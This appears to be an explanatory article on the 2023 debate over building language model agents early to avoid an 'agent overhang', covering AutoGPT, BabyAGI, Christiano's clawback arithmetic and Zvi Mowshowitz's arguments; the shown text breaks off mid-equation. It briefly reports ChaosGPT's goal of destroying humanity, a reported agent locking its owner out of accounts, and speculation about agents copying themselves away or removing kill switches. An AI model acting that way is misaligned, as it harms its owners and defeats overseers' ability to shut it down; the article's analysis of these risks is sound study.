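# The overhang argument for advancing language model agents early

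## Language model agents in 2023 and the idea of an overhang

Writers on AI risk put forward the overhang argument in the spring of 2023, when programmers had begun to turn chatbots into agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps. Supporters argued that people should build agents early, while the models inside them were weak, because the gap between what models made possible and what agents did would otherwise grow and later close suddenly. Opponents objected that closing the gap is itself progress in AI capabilities, and that speeding it up brings the dangers of AI nearer.

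The software that set off the dispute was a few weeks old and worked badly.

### How a language model becomes an agent

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what is likely to come next in any passage. The model answers a question by adding one likely fragment of text after another. OpenAI's ChatGPT lets users chat with such a model. OpenAI's newest model at the time was GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

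A language model on its own can only output text. It can write a web search query but cannot run it. The exchange also stops after each answer, so a person has to read the reply, decide what to do next and type again, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* explained to a general audience in April 2023.

Scaffolding gets around both limits. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, defines it as code built around a language model to augment what the model can do. The definition excludes changes to the model's internals, such as further training. In practice, scaffolding (or a "harness") consists of prompts, a store of past results, tools and the code that connects them. A language model agent combines a model with scaffolding that calls it repeatedly, lets it use tools and feeds the results back, so that the system pursues a goal over many steps.

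The best-known agent of 2023 was AutoGPT. Lilian Weng (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, reprinted the standing instructions that AutoGPT sent to the model. They show the cycle AutoGPT would follow if, for example, a user asked it to compare waterproof boots.

1. The user sets a goal. They type in a name for the agent, a short description and up to five goals, here "compare waterproof boots under $200 and save the comparison to a file". The program pastes these into a fixed message, which also lists twenty commands that the model may use. There is a command for searching Google, and others for reading a web page, writing to a file, running a Python program or sending a tweet.

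2. The model lists tasks. The program sends the message to GPT-4 and gets back text in a prescribed format, with some reasoning, a short bulleted plan, a criticism of that plan and one command. The plan might be to find reviews, read them and write a table. The command might be a Google search for boots.

3. The program acts. Ordinary code picks the command out of the reply and asks the user to approve it. The user types "y", and the code runs the search.

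4. The program stores the result in a memory outside the model, by default a file on the user's computer. It needs one because a model can take in only so much text at a time. The instructions put this short-term memory at about 4,000 words and direct the model to save anything important to files.

5. The model reprioritises. The program sends the instructions again, now with the search results and any relevant memories, and the model writes a revised plan and a new command, perhaps to open the first review.

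The cycle repeats until the model issues the "task complete" command or the user stops the program. The model only produces text, and the scaffolding carries out every action. This makes the system fragile, because the code has no command to run if a reply is in slightly the wrong format. Weng noted that much of AutoGPT's code was for parsing the model's replies.

The approval in step 3 was optional. *Auto-GPT* had a "continuous mode" that skipped it. Its developers advised in the README file against using this mode, because the agent might run forever or do things the user would not have authorised.

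### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, uploaded AutoGPT to GitHub on 30 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). At about the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capital investor in Seattle, was testing whether GPT-4 could run a start-up by itself. He posted his prototype, a friend jokingly named it BabyAGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and the name stuck. Nakajima added a note that he did not mean to imply it was AGI.

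BabyAGI was much the simpler of the two. Nakajima wrote in the README for *babyagi* that the published script had 140 lines, 105 of them code. The script ran in an endless loop. It took the first task from a list, sent it to an OpenAI model together with the objective, and saved the answer in a database. It then prompted the model for new tasks based on that answer, prompted it again to put the list in a better order, and started over. Kahn reported that the original version did not carry out the actions it came up with, though other developers soon wrote versions that did. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a tutorial from the makers of a popular toolkit for agents, shows that without tools the program produces a sensible list of tasks but no concrete results.

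Both projects spread very fast. AutoGPT had gone mostly unnoticed until late March, according to the internet-culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme. On 21 April it passed 100,000 stars on GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* reported that AutoGPT had more stars than the programming language Go, and that BabyAGI had 12,000. Users posted videos of agents that looked for sales leads, researched products or wrote and debugged software. The code was free, but users paid OpenAI for every call to the model. Investors had already put $415 million into Adept AI, one of several start-ups developing commercial assistants.

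In April 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz looked for real achievements by these agents and found almost none, as he reported in *On AutoGPT*. Some users said AutoGPT was good at market research. The other favourable reports covered things that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot could already do, though AutoGPT perhaps needed less prodding. The agents got stuck in loops, strayed from their goals and left work unfinished. Mowshowitz also took the lack of success stories as a sign that the agents were achieving little, because people who get impressive results from a new tool usually boast about them. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* likewise described general-purpose agents as capable of little beyond making lists, although some users did get BabyAGI to produce working code with a lot of guidance. AutoGPT's developers called it "just an experiment" and asked anyone who got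 it to perform well in a complex business setting to share the results.

These are impressions, gathered within weeks of release. Better evidence came in November, when *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for AI assistants. One of the paper's authors was a member of the AutoGPT project. The test's 466 questions are easy for people but tedious. One asks the assistant to find the enrolment figure for a particular clinical trial on a government website. People got 92% right. On the 300 questions whose answers were kept private, AutoGPT running on GPT-4 scored 5% and GPT-4 alone scored 4%, according to a table in *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), a paper about a later agent. That is 15 questions against 12, a difference that could easily be luck. On questions of medium difficulty, AutoGPT did worse than GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 reached nearly 15% when a person picked suitable plug-ins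 for each question, which suggests that tools helped and that AutoGPT was bad at choosing and using them.

For comparison, a standard agent in *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) gets 76.4% on GAIA's 165 validation questions. These differ from the private questions, and the rise comes partly from better models and partly from better scaffolding, but the starting point was still very low.

The most convincing agents of that April ran in a simulated world. Researchers at Stanford and Google filled a small town with 25 characters and had a language model control each one. The scaffolding kept a written log of everything a character observed, retrieved entries by how recent, important and relevant they were, and occasionally prompted the model to draw general conclusions from them. One character planned a Valentine's Day party, and the others spread the news and asked each other out. The agents didn't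 have to get anything right about the real world, which may be why they worked so much better.

On 5 April an anonymous user posted a video of ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that it was a modified AutoGPT running on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4. The agent planned to find the most destructive weapons available and ran a few Google searches. It found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and tweeted about it. According to Know Your Meme, it also tried to recruit other AI tools and failed.

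ChaosGPT posed no threat. The Center for AI Safety used it to illustrate the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many people are able to do something harmful, it takes only one to do it. ChaosGPT is evidence about people more than about machines, since somebody had given AutoGPT the worst goal they could think of within a week of its release. Any view of what agents will do has to allow for users like that.

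### What "overhang" means

An overhang is possible improvement that has built up unused and that someone could realise quickly by investing in it. It can form only if one thing, such as computer chips or language models, keeps improving while something that depends on it lags behind. Writers on AI use the word for at least four different gaps, and an argument that is sound for one may fail for another.

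The oldest kind of overhang is the hardware overhang, meaning spare computing power. *Hardware overhang*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes a world that already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems by the time anyone writes the software for one. Many more would then follow the first almost at once. Had the software come earlier, while computing was still expensive, powerful systems would have stayed rare for a while. Some people who worried about AI concluded that it was better to advance AI quickly, so that the most capable systems would always use up most of the world's hardware and change would come gradually. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes this reasoning and calls it suicidal, on the grounds that nobody is close to knowing how to make a powerful AI system pursue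 the goals its makers intend. The argument about agents follows the same reasoning, with models in place of chips.

"Hardware overhang" has a second meaning in the debate over pausing AI. If governments banned progress in AI for five years while chips kept improving, developers could train much larger systems as soon as the ban ended, and AI might jump back to its old trend. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good case of it. The nearest was the land speed record, which stalled when war broke out in 1939 and made little further progress until 1963, when cars with jet engines raised it sharply for two years, though not quite to the earlier trend. This is a reason not to assume that a technology always catches up after a halt. It is weaker evidence about agents, because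 the study concerned halts that came from outside, such as a war or a ban, and nobody had banned agents. People use the term so loosely that *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short post, advises them either to define it each time or to drop it.

The term "overhang" is also used for abilities that a model already has but nobody has found. A better prompt can be enough to reveal them. In March 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He argued that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do when they released it. The public would find out over the following years, and until then nobody would know the full range of misuses either.

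In *AI for self empowerment* (2026), OpenAI uses "capability overhang" in a different sense, to mean the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. These capabilities are already known and on sale, but people have not yet put them to use. The company cites its own usage data, in which a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. Three days later, Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) extended the phrase to the gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everyone else. The proposed remedy is wider adoption of AI tools, which OpenAI has a commercial interest in promoting. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), suspected that talk of a gap was a way to avoid admitting that the product did not yet have a clear market. The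 2023 risk argument does not depend on this gap in customers' use of AI.

That argument depends on the agent overhang, a term Zvi introduced in his post on AutoGPT. It is the gap between what a model could achieve with good scaffolding or agent training and what existing agents achieve with that model. Zvi thought the gap was wide in April 2023 because almost everything around the model was crude. Agents had poor memory and terrible interfaces, and nobody had tried the obvious ways to keep them from looping or getting distracted. He expected better scaffolding alone to produce several large jumps in ability.

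Only one side of this gap can be measured. GAIA scores show how well existing agents perform, but not how GPT-4 would have scored with scaffolding that nobody had yet written. AutoGPT's failures also left the size of the overhang unclear. The overhang was large if GPT-4 was a strong model in a bad harness, but very small if the model was too weak to stay on a task in any harness. Zvi was unsure how far scaffolding could go, and he expected tinkering with agents to show which failures came from the model and which from the code around it.

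## The argument for building agents while models are weak

Zvi did not know how far better scaffolding could take GPT-4, but he was confident that it was good for people to start finding out immediately. His post on AutoGPT is one of the two main statements of the overhang argument, and it focuses on what people learn when weak agents fail. Paul Christiano made the other in July 2023, arguing from what happens to the supply of easy improvements. Christiano had led a team at OpenAI that trained language models on human feedback, and then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

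### Meeting agents one step at a time

Zvi began with the plan he would have preferred, which he called Plan A. GPT-4 on its own only answered questions, and a much later model might still work that way even if it were superhuman at many tasks. People could ask it how to make humans smarter or how to build safe fusion power plants, and it would give its best answer without acting to bring the result about. With that help, they could take their time working out whether and how to build agents.

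Zvi doubted Plan A for two reasons. First, a model that predicts human text well has to predict what people do in pursuit of their goals, so it might start to behave like an agent during training without anyone intending it. He did not know whether or when this would happen. The second reason settled the matter for him: Plan A fails as soon as somebody wraps the model in code that makes it an agent, and AutoGPT's users were already doing that.

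The remaining option was Plan B, which was to start building agents with the models people already have if they are certain to build them at some point. Each new model then produces somewhat more capable agents, and society gets used to them gradually. Some agents will fail in ways that serve as warnings (Zvi wrote "fire alarms"), and people will have chances to correct their mistakes. If everyone waited until models were much stronger, the first agents people encountered would already be highly capable. Zvi thought that early exposure would help with both small dangers, such as malware, and the danger of human extinction.

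In 2023, an agent that could spend its owner's money might order the wrong boots, or run all night and leave a large bill from OpenAI. The annoyed owner would set a spending limit, and other users would hear about it and do the same. If the first agent to make this kind of mistake is running a bank's payments, people will learn the same lesson from a much larger loss.

Zvi wanted people to run experiments at every stage to learn how much damage agents could do. He suggested, for example, putting an agent into an online game, telling it to collect as much gold as possible, and seeing whether it took over the game world. Nobody would tell it to take over, but the game would have to make that possible. Eve Online, for instance, lets players pay for subscriptions with in-game currency, so a successful agent could keep opening new accounts. He warned that an agent able to take over a game by persuading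 its human players might also act outside the game. The experiment is only safe while agents are too weak to do that, which is also his reason for starting early.

Zvi also took up a suggestion from Amjad Masad, the head of the programming company Replit, that the ultimate test of an agent is whether it can make money. He asked readers to say in advance whether an agent that earned its own living would alarm them and, if not, what would. People who haven't committed to an answer beforehand can explain away almost any result.

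### "Dry tinder"

Christiano addressed the question when ARC Evals, a team at his non-profit that later became the independent evaluator METR, asked him to explain why he thought it should publish more of its findings. The team tested whether AI systems were becoming capable of catastrophic harm, and much of that work involved building agents and seeing what they could do. Publishing the findings might help other people build better agents sooner, so he had to estimate how bad that would be.

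Companies were investing billions of dollars in scaling, which means training larger models with more computing power. Christiano reasoned that if they were spending only millions on agents, and agent design mattered a lot to what AI could do overall, a small extra investment in agents would buy a large improvement. The longer investors neglected agents, the more of these easy improvements would accumulate, and he compared the result to "dry tinder". Once agents looked profitable, investors would rush in and make the easy improvements in a burst. Work on agents in 2023 would make some of them early and leave fewer for later.

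The clawback is the slower progress that follows a speed-up. Christiano guessed that it would cancel about half of any speed-up, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 90%. He expected part of it to come from work on particular uses. For example, a company that wants an agent to handle insurance claims has to adapt and test it extensively for that job, and if someone does this work early, later investors don't have to repeat it.

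He thought that the same reasoning applied to some extent to most investment in AI that year. If AI companies bought every available chip, they could train bigger models the next year. After that, they would have to wait for TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to make more chips, and then for new factories. But he thought the effect was stronger for agents than for hardware, because a neglected field is easier to expand later.

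Christiano himself pointed out two weaknesses in the argument. First, some progress takes time, whatever the budget. If researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next, starting early brings every later result forward, and later investment cannot make up the difference. Second, he thought that technical factors, more than investment, would largely decide whether agents succeeded. To the extent that this is right, extra money speeds agents up less, and the overhang is also smaller.

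If a later slowdown offsets only half of the early speed-up, progress is still faster overall, so the argument needs another premise. Christiano believed that time would be more useful later, when researchers could study powerful systems directly and governments had stronger reasons to act. He also thought that agents built from human-readable steps were safer than larger models working alone, a claim that does not depend on the overhang.

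### The earlier argument about human feedback

Christiano had made a similar argument in January 2023, before AutoGPT existed, to defend his own past work. Between 2017 and 2020 he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give highly rated ones. Some people in AI safety thought the work had done harm, because it made models more useful and profitable and so brought dangerous ones closer.

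One of his replies was that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. People would have kept underestimating what models could do, so progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He made a similar argument about limiting the size of models, since developers would later scale up faster from a lower level of spending. He would rather see the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

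The RLHF overhang forms because people misjudge the models, while the agent overhang forms because they invest too little in building agents. Misjudgement can cause underinvestment, but investors may also know that agents have potential and still prefer to buy chips.

Commenters immediately raised the obvious test case, ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT made such an impression because the public had not noticed how good the models already were. He thought they would have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

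Both men were describing a gap that closed suddenly, but they disagreed about how much difference ChatGPT's release made. If Christiano was right, it moved the race forward by a few months. The estimates can't be tested directly, so they rest on judgements about what Google and Microsoft would have done without ChatGPT. Christiano did not think that closing an overhang was always good, and he accepted that a reasonable person could call the release a really destructive decision by OpenAI.

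### Five premises

The two arguments about agents draw on five premises.

1. Agents are inevitable. People will build them out of language models, whatever those who worry about the risks would prefer.
2. Agent work gets too little money compared with scaling.
3. Easy improvements run out. Once programmers have found a good way to give an agent a memory, nobody can gain the same improvement a second time.
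4. Weak agents fail survivably.
5. People learn from the failures, and what they learn still helps when agents are stronger.

Zvi's argument works only if agents are inevitable, because otherwise Plan A is available and better. It also requires that early agents fail without doing irreparable damage and that people make changes in response. Starting early would only bring irreparable damage forward, and harmless failures that changed nothing would leave society no better prepared for powerful agents.

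Christiano's clawback does not depend on either claim about failure. Even if AutoGPT's users had learned nothing about safety from it, the programmers who stopped it from going round in loops would still have used up an easy improvement, leaving one fewer for later investors to find. The clawback requires that agents are neglected now, that easy improvements run out, and that large investments eventually arrive. Without those investments, there would be no later burst of progress to slow down. Learning does matter to his argument that the trade might be worthwhile, because he expects researchers and governments to use the later time well. But they would be learning from powerful systems, and the weak agents of 2023 need not have taught them anything.

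In 2023 the evidence for these premises was uneven. A reader of Zvi's post on LessWrong sharply disputed the premise that agents were inevitable. Zvi had written that humanity had in effect asked people not to build agents, and that it had not gone well. The reader replied that the only evidence for this was AutoGPT itself, and that hardly anyone had really asked. The reader said that people in AI safety had disliked the idea for years but had resisted it only feebly, and that the policy specialists among them were not calling for a ban.

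The objection is partly fair. Nobody tried to stop people from building AutoGPT, so it is weak evidence about what a determined effort to stop them would achieve. OpenAI, for instance, could have refused to serve programs that called its models in a loop. But Christiano noted that programmers had independently come up with tools like AutoGPT several times, and that these tools caught on before they worked. Users also independently discovered "chain of thought", which means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, several times within two months of the release of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. When many people reach an idea independently, discouraging some of them does not delay it for long.

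Another reason to expect agents was the money to be made from them. Zvi called them the next great commercial prize, and investors seemed to agree, judging by the $415 million they had put into Adept. The writer Sarah Constantin, whose essay Zvi discussed at length, doubted that the financial incentives to solve agents' deeper problems were very strong, but Zvi was sure that this was wrong.

That sum also counts against the premise that work on agents was neglected. Adept alone had raised hundreds of millions, whereas Christiano's example assumed millions for the whole field. But Adept was developing its own model, which Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* lists as the ACT-1 Action Transformer, so part of its funding was for models. AutoGPT and BabyAGI each began as one person's project. Scaffolding alone probably did get too little money in 2023, but agent work more broadly was already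 attracting a good deal.

The claims that agents are inevitable and that they are neglected are also in tension. The stronger the commercial incentive to build agents, the sooner investors will fund them without encouragement, and the less time an overhang has to build up. The argument works best if investment is certain to come but slow to arrive.

ChaosGPT was a good example of a survivable failure. The Center for AI Safety judged that it lacked both the intelligence and the means to use the weapons it looked up. Agents like AutoGPT also had to send every step to OpenAI, which could stop them by cutting off access. An agent that runs on a downloaded model cannot be stopped this way. The Center nevertheless saw the new agents as a step towards dangerous AI, because they reduced human oversight.

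This premise has to stop being true at some point, and the argument doesn't include a date for when that will happen. Current agents are always weaker than future ones, so anyone can say "better now than later" in any year. Zvi said it again in early 2026, in *Welcome to Moltbook*. Moltbook was a social network on which AI agents posted, many of them running on an agent program called OpenClaw. Anyone could access its database, which included the keys needed to post under an agent's name. Zvi was glad to see this while it was "Mostly Harmless", and he expected almost all the damage to fall on people who had chosen to take the risk. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond was also grateful that the security problems had emerged while the stakes were fairly low.

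In one story from Moltbook, an agent told to save the environment reportedly locked its owner out of his accounts until a friend unplugged the small computer it ran on. In *Welcome to Moltbook*, Zvi was suspicious of the story and guessed that it began as a joke and got out of hand. He also thought that agents were close to being able to copy themselves to a rented server before anyone could unplug them. Once they could, a similar failure might no longer be survivable.

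The premise about learning had some early support. A reader of Zvi's post wrote a "kill switch" for AutoGPT and offered the code to the project. Another reader welcomed it but said that the harder problem was to make an agent that would not notice the switch and remove it. Weak agents cannot test a defence against that, so some of what people learn from them will not carry over to stronger ones. A third reader expected social pressure to make owners more careful, because when an agent harmed someone, the press would make a scandal of it and everyone would ask why the owner had not told it to avoid hurting people.

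Zvi had said only that people would "hopefully" get their chances to correct mistakes, and his own forecasts were gloomier. He expected the people who test new models to find things that everyone involved would once have called a reason not to release. The developers would then announce some safeguards, change their criteria and release the model anyway. He also predicted that by the end of 2023 someone would have set an agent loose on the internet with no means of shutting it down, and that people would be in denial about what this implied. If these forecasts were right, few people would respond to the warning signs, and Plan B would have little advantage beyond a gentler start.

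### What Christiano did not claim

Christiano was ambivalent about the net effect of better agent design, though he is often cited as a supporter of speeding up agents. He tentatively guessed that the effect was positive, partly because of a separate claim that agents made of readable steps are safer. He was hesitant about deliberately accelerating agents for safety, and he strongly discouraged anyone from making it their project. Researchers who wanted more capable AI were already looking for the same improvements, so a safety-minded person who joined them would change very little.

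If agents are coming whatever anyone does, a small contribution to them is less worrying but also less useful. He concluded that people with another good reason to study agents, such as measuring what they can do, should worry less about speeding up their development.

He also did not think faster AI progress was good in general. He believed the world would have been safer if it had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million and on worse computers, because further progress would then have been harder to pay for and easier to regulate. By 2023 he thought acceleration did more harm than good, because society had started to put real effort into understanding and adapting to AI, and scaling was already distressingly fast.

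This distinction was at issue in March 2026, when Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay on how economic thinking can mislead people about politics. One of his examples was the idea that speeding up AI is useful for preventing overhangs, and he linked to Christiano's two posts from 2023. A commenter called this summary misleading and pointed to a passage in which Christiano says that accelerating AI progress is generally bad. Ngo defended it by quoting the "dry tinder" and RLHF passages. He then conceded that readers might think Christiano favoured some work mainly because it sped up AI, and changed the text to say that benefits from preventing overhangs can "largely offset" the harms of faster progress.

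The commenter still disliked the word "offset". Christiano was adding up all the consequences of one kind of work, and nobody can choose only some of them. Smaller overhangs made the side effect of faster progress less bad than it looked, but the work needed some other benefit to be worth doing.

Ngo's revised sentence is close to what Christiano wrote. Christiano had said that overhang effects would cancel most of the gain from avoiding RLHF, and that he would be ambivalent about the speed of agent progress even if agents had no bearing on safety. The commenter was right, though, about how people may use the argument. It can excuse faster progress as a side effect of other work, but it is a much weaker reason to speed up on purpose. Ngo gave the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who by Ngo's account justified moving quickly by pointing to spare computing power, until it became more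 useful to push for more chips.

### If existing models were already powerful enough

Christiano considered an extreme case in which the language models of 2023 could already transform the world and lacked only the right agent design. He thought this would strengthen his position.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system becomes transformative at 100 on some scale of ability. GPT-4 reaches 10 with AutoGPT's code around it and would reach 100 with the best possible scaffolding. The next model would reach 20 with AutoGPT's code and 200 with the best scaffolding. If programmers develop the best scaffolding while GPT-4 is the newest model, the first transformative agent will be at 100. If they develop it only after the next model is out, agents may jump from 20 to 200 at once, far beyond anything people have learned to handle. Christiano called this overshooting.

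Zvi's argument is much weaker in this case. AutoGPT would have been harmless only because its code was bad, and the tinkering he welcomed could have produced a dangerous agent at any time. The rise from 10 to 100 might still have been gradual if the code had improved in small steps. But Zvi expected several large jumps, and a large jump that starts near the danger level leaves little chance of a survivable failure.

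Christiano's argument still holds in this case, but it leads to a different recommendation. He wrote that by far the most important task would be to notice the overhang and slow down progress beyond GPT-4. People could then get transformative work out of models that were still relatively safe. This plan requires both better agents and slower scaling, and building better agents alone could backfire. If programmers perfect the scaffolding on GPT-4 while companies keep scaling, they can put the next model straight into the finished scaffolding, and it can reach 200 soon after its release. Closing the agent overhang prevents a sudden jump from neglected scaffolding, but it also means that every improvement in models produces more capable agents almost at once.

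Someone would also have to notice the overhang, and AutoGPT's poor results could not show whether there was one. The most direct way to find out was serious elicitation: building the best agents anyone could with GPT-4. Measuring the gap this way would also close part of it.

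## The arithmetic of speeding up now and slowing down later

Closing part of the agent overhang early speeds AI up now and, if Christiano was right about the clawback, slows it down later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the lost time the later slowdown returns and how useful that time is. Christiano guessed at both numbers, and one line of algebra shows what follows from them.

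### When the trade pays

Suppose that work on agents brings AI progress forward by one day. People lose a day that they could have spent preparing for dangerous AI. The clawback later gives them c days back. If one of those later days is worth r present days, the returned time is worth c × r, and the net value of the trade in present days is

cr − 1.

The trade is worthwhile when c is greater than 1/r. Christiano's best guess for agents was c = 0.5, and he thought a later day was probably worth about two present ones (r = 2). The net value is then 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the trade breaks even. He had made the same calculation in years rather than days in February 2023, when he replied to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture that argued against speeding up AI as a way to improve safety.

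When speeding up now in exchange for slowing down later breaks even, dangerous AI still arrives half a day sooner. The trade appeals only to someone who would accept less total time in exchange for more time near the end.

Christiano put r well above 1 because he expected researchers and governments to make better use of later time. He expected technical work on the risks to grow enormously as AI systems became dangerous. For policy, he thought an extra day in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected that value to double several more times.

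He also considered the objection to the policy estimate that most of the value may come from altruists who would study AI policy however strong the systems were, in which case later days would not be much more productive. He didn't find this plausible, because policy research had grown and improved as AI advanced.

Several doublings would put r at 4 or more. Christiano went higher for some technical work, writing in February that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done close to a catastrophe, though he thought the average gap was smaller. The table gives cr − 1 for a range of guesses.

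| Days returned per day of speed-up (c) | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 | −6 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 8 |

If none of the lost time is recovered later, the value of later days makes no difference. With r at 2, the net effect ranges from losing a whole day to gaining most of one as c goes from zero to 0.9, the range Christiano considers plausible. His uncertainty about c is therefore enough to leave open whether speeding up now is a net gain or a net loss.

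The two numbers, c and r, also depend on each other. Christiano expected AI systems to eventually do much of the research themselves, which would make later days more valuable but also harder to win back. If AI doubles the speed of all research, a later day is worth twice as much, but improvements that would have taken researchers half a day take them a quarter of a day. The product cr stays the same, so raising r for this reason also lowers c.

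The timing of the returned days also matters. Christiano's high values of r apply to a time when AI systems are very powerful. If the slowdown comes a year after the speed-up, when agents are only a little better than before, r may be close to 1, in which case the trade is a net loss even if c is 0.9.

Christiano added in a footnote that c averages zero over all kinds of AI progress. If everything moves forward by one day, dangerous AI arrives one day sooner, with no later slowdown to offset it. So if c is positive for some kinds of progress, it must be negative for others, where a day of speed-up makes dangerous AI arrive more than a day sooner. Suppose half of all progress comes from software, with c = 0.5, and half from chips, with c = −0.5. When both move forward by a day, software contributes half a day, but later slowdown offsets half of that, leaving a quarter. Chips contribute half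 a day that grows to three quarters, which brings the total to one day.

He thought c was probably above zero for all software and for investment specific to machine learning, and well below zero for more and better computing hardware. He reasoned that areas with little investment can expand more easily later. The clawback therefore cannot justify speeding up AI as a whole. It can only favour one kind of progress over another, and the case for agents weakens as investors put more money into them.

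### A toy example

An invented example shows what c depends on. Suppose that ten improvements to scaffolding remain, and agents become dangerous once programmers have found all ten. Programmers find one a year for two years, then large investments raise the rate to five a year. They find the remaining eight in 1.6 years, so the search ends after 3.6 years.

Now suppose someone finds one extra improvement today, equal to a year's progress at the present rate, leaving nine to find. Programmers find two of them in the slow period and seven in the fast one, and the search ends after 3.4 years. Agents are a year ahead at the start but only 0.2 years (about ten weeks) ahead at the end, so c = 0.8. The lead shrinks because programmers in the fast period work five times as fast.

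This assumes the investors arrive on the same date either way. They may instead notice that agents have improved and arrive sooner. The last column of the table gives the net value in present years for r = 2.

| What happens | Surge begins (years) | Search ends (years) | c | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra find | 2 | 3.6 | – | – |
| Extra find, investors do not react | 2 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
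| Extra find, surge half a year earlier | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Extra find, surge a year earlier | 1 | 2.6 | 0 | −1 |
| Extra find, surge a year and a half earlier | 0.5 | 2.2 | −0.4 | −1.8 |

The investment response decides the sign. In general, if programmers work at rate s before the surge and rate f during it, and a year of early progress brings the surge forward by d years, then

c = (1 − s/f)(1 − d).

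The first factor measures how neglected agents are at the start. If the surge only doubles the rate of progress, c is at most 0.5, even if investors ignore the early success. If extra money cannot speed up the work, s equals f and c is zero. The second factor measures how strongly investors react. With a fivefold surge and r = 2, the trade is worthwhile only if the extra find brings the surge forward by less than about four and a half months.

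Christiano's guess of 0.5 already allowed for some reaction. He wrote in February that making AI look a year better would probably bring the overall timeline forward by about half a year. Progress also depends on growing investment, better chips, people training for the field and companies building products. All of these would speed up if AI looked better, but he thought by less than a year, because they take time. In the example, d is therefore between 0 and 1.

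The example also assumes that agents become dangerous after the surge. If they became dangerous at the second improvement, that would take two years without the extra find and one year with it. The whole year would be lost, because the fast period, when lost time is regained, would come after agents were already dangerous.

A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* who worked at OpenAI described a world like this, in which closing an overhang is the only step left before AGI. Closing it faster would obviously be bad. At the opposite extreme, the commenter imagined that AGI is certain to arrive in a fixed number of years, and that someone can press a button that completes half of the remaining research at once and then freezes all progress for half of the remaining time. AGI still arrives on schedule, but people have much more capable systems to study during the first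 half of the wait. In the formula, this is c = 1, and pressing the button is beneficial if later days are worth more than present ones.

The commenter thought that closing an overhang was obviously good only under conditions close to those of the button. It must be almost certain that someone would close the overhang anyway, and the early success must not attract money or help researchers find further improvements. AutoGPT fit the condition about money poorly, since it drew enormous attention before it worked.

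In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and Habryka tried to estimate the response to another success, ChatGPT. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, so the extra $10 billion he attributed to ChatGPT was 2–5% of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed that the release as a whole brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

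Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. He expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending did, and he saw a small chance that the race between Google and Microsoft would matter far more than the money. Another commenter thought his total was much too high and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in total. If so, an extra $10 billion would have been a much larger share of the investment.

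Even a few weeks can matter, because c depends on the size of the response relative to the advance that caused it. An agent that is only slightly better than its predecessors but looks far more impressive could set off a response like the one to ChatGPT. It would then bring the surge forward by more than its own contribution to progress, and c would be negative.

### Do early gains compound?

Conjecture had a different reason for expecting early gains to do harm. It argued that progress in AI looks exponential until a line of research is exhausted, so a small early push has large effects later. Its post included a hypothetical graph with two rising curves, one slightly ahead from an early stage, and a line marking the first "lethal" AGI. The curve with the early push reached that line much sooner.

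Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind whose views the post also criticised, replied that the "small" push in the graph moved AI forward by a third to a half of all the time left before the catastrophe. Richard Korzekwa, the director of AI Impacts, agreed that the push was large. He said that one curve was about twice as high as the other when it reached AGI, so the push had immediately doubled AI progress. He added that if a jump brings AGI in 10 years instead of 15, it must be worth five years of progress.

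Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound, and gave investment as an example. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, and this grows by 20% a year, the total after ten years will be about $12.4 billion higher.

Shah replied with an equation. Exponential progress means that capability C grows in proportion to its current level:

dC/dt = kC.

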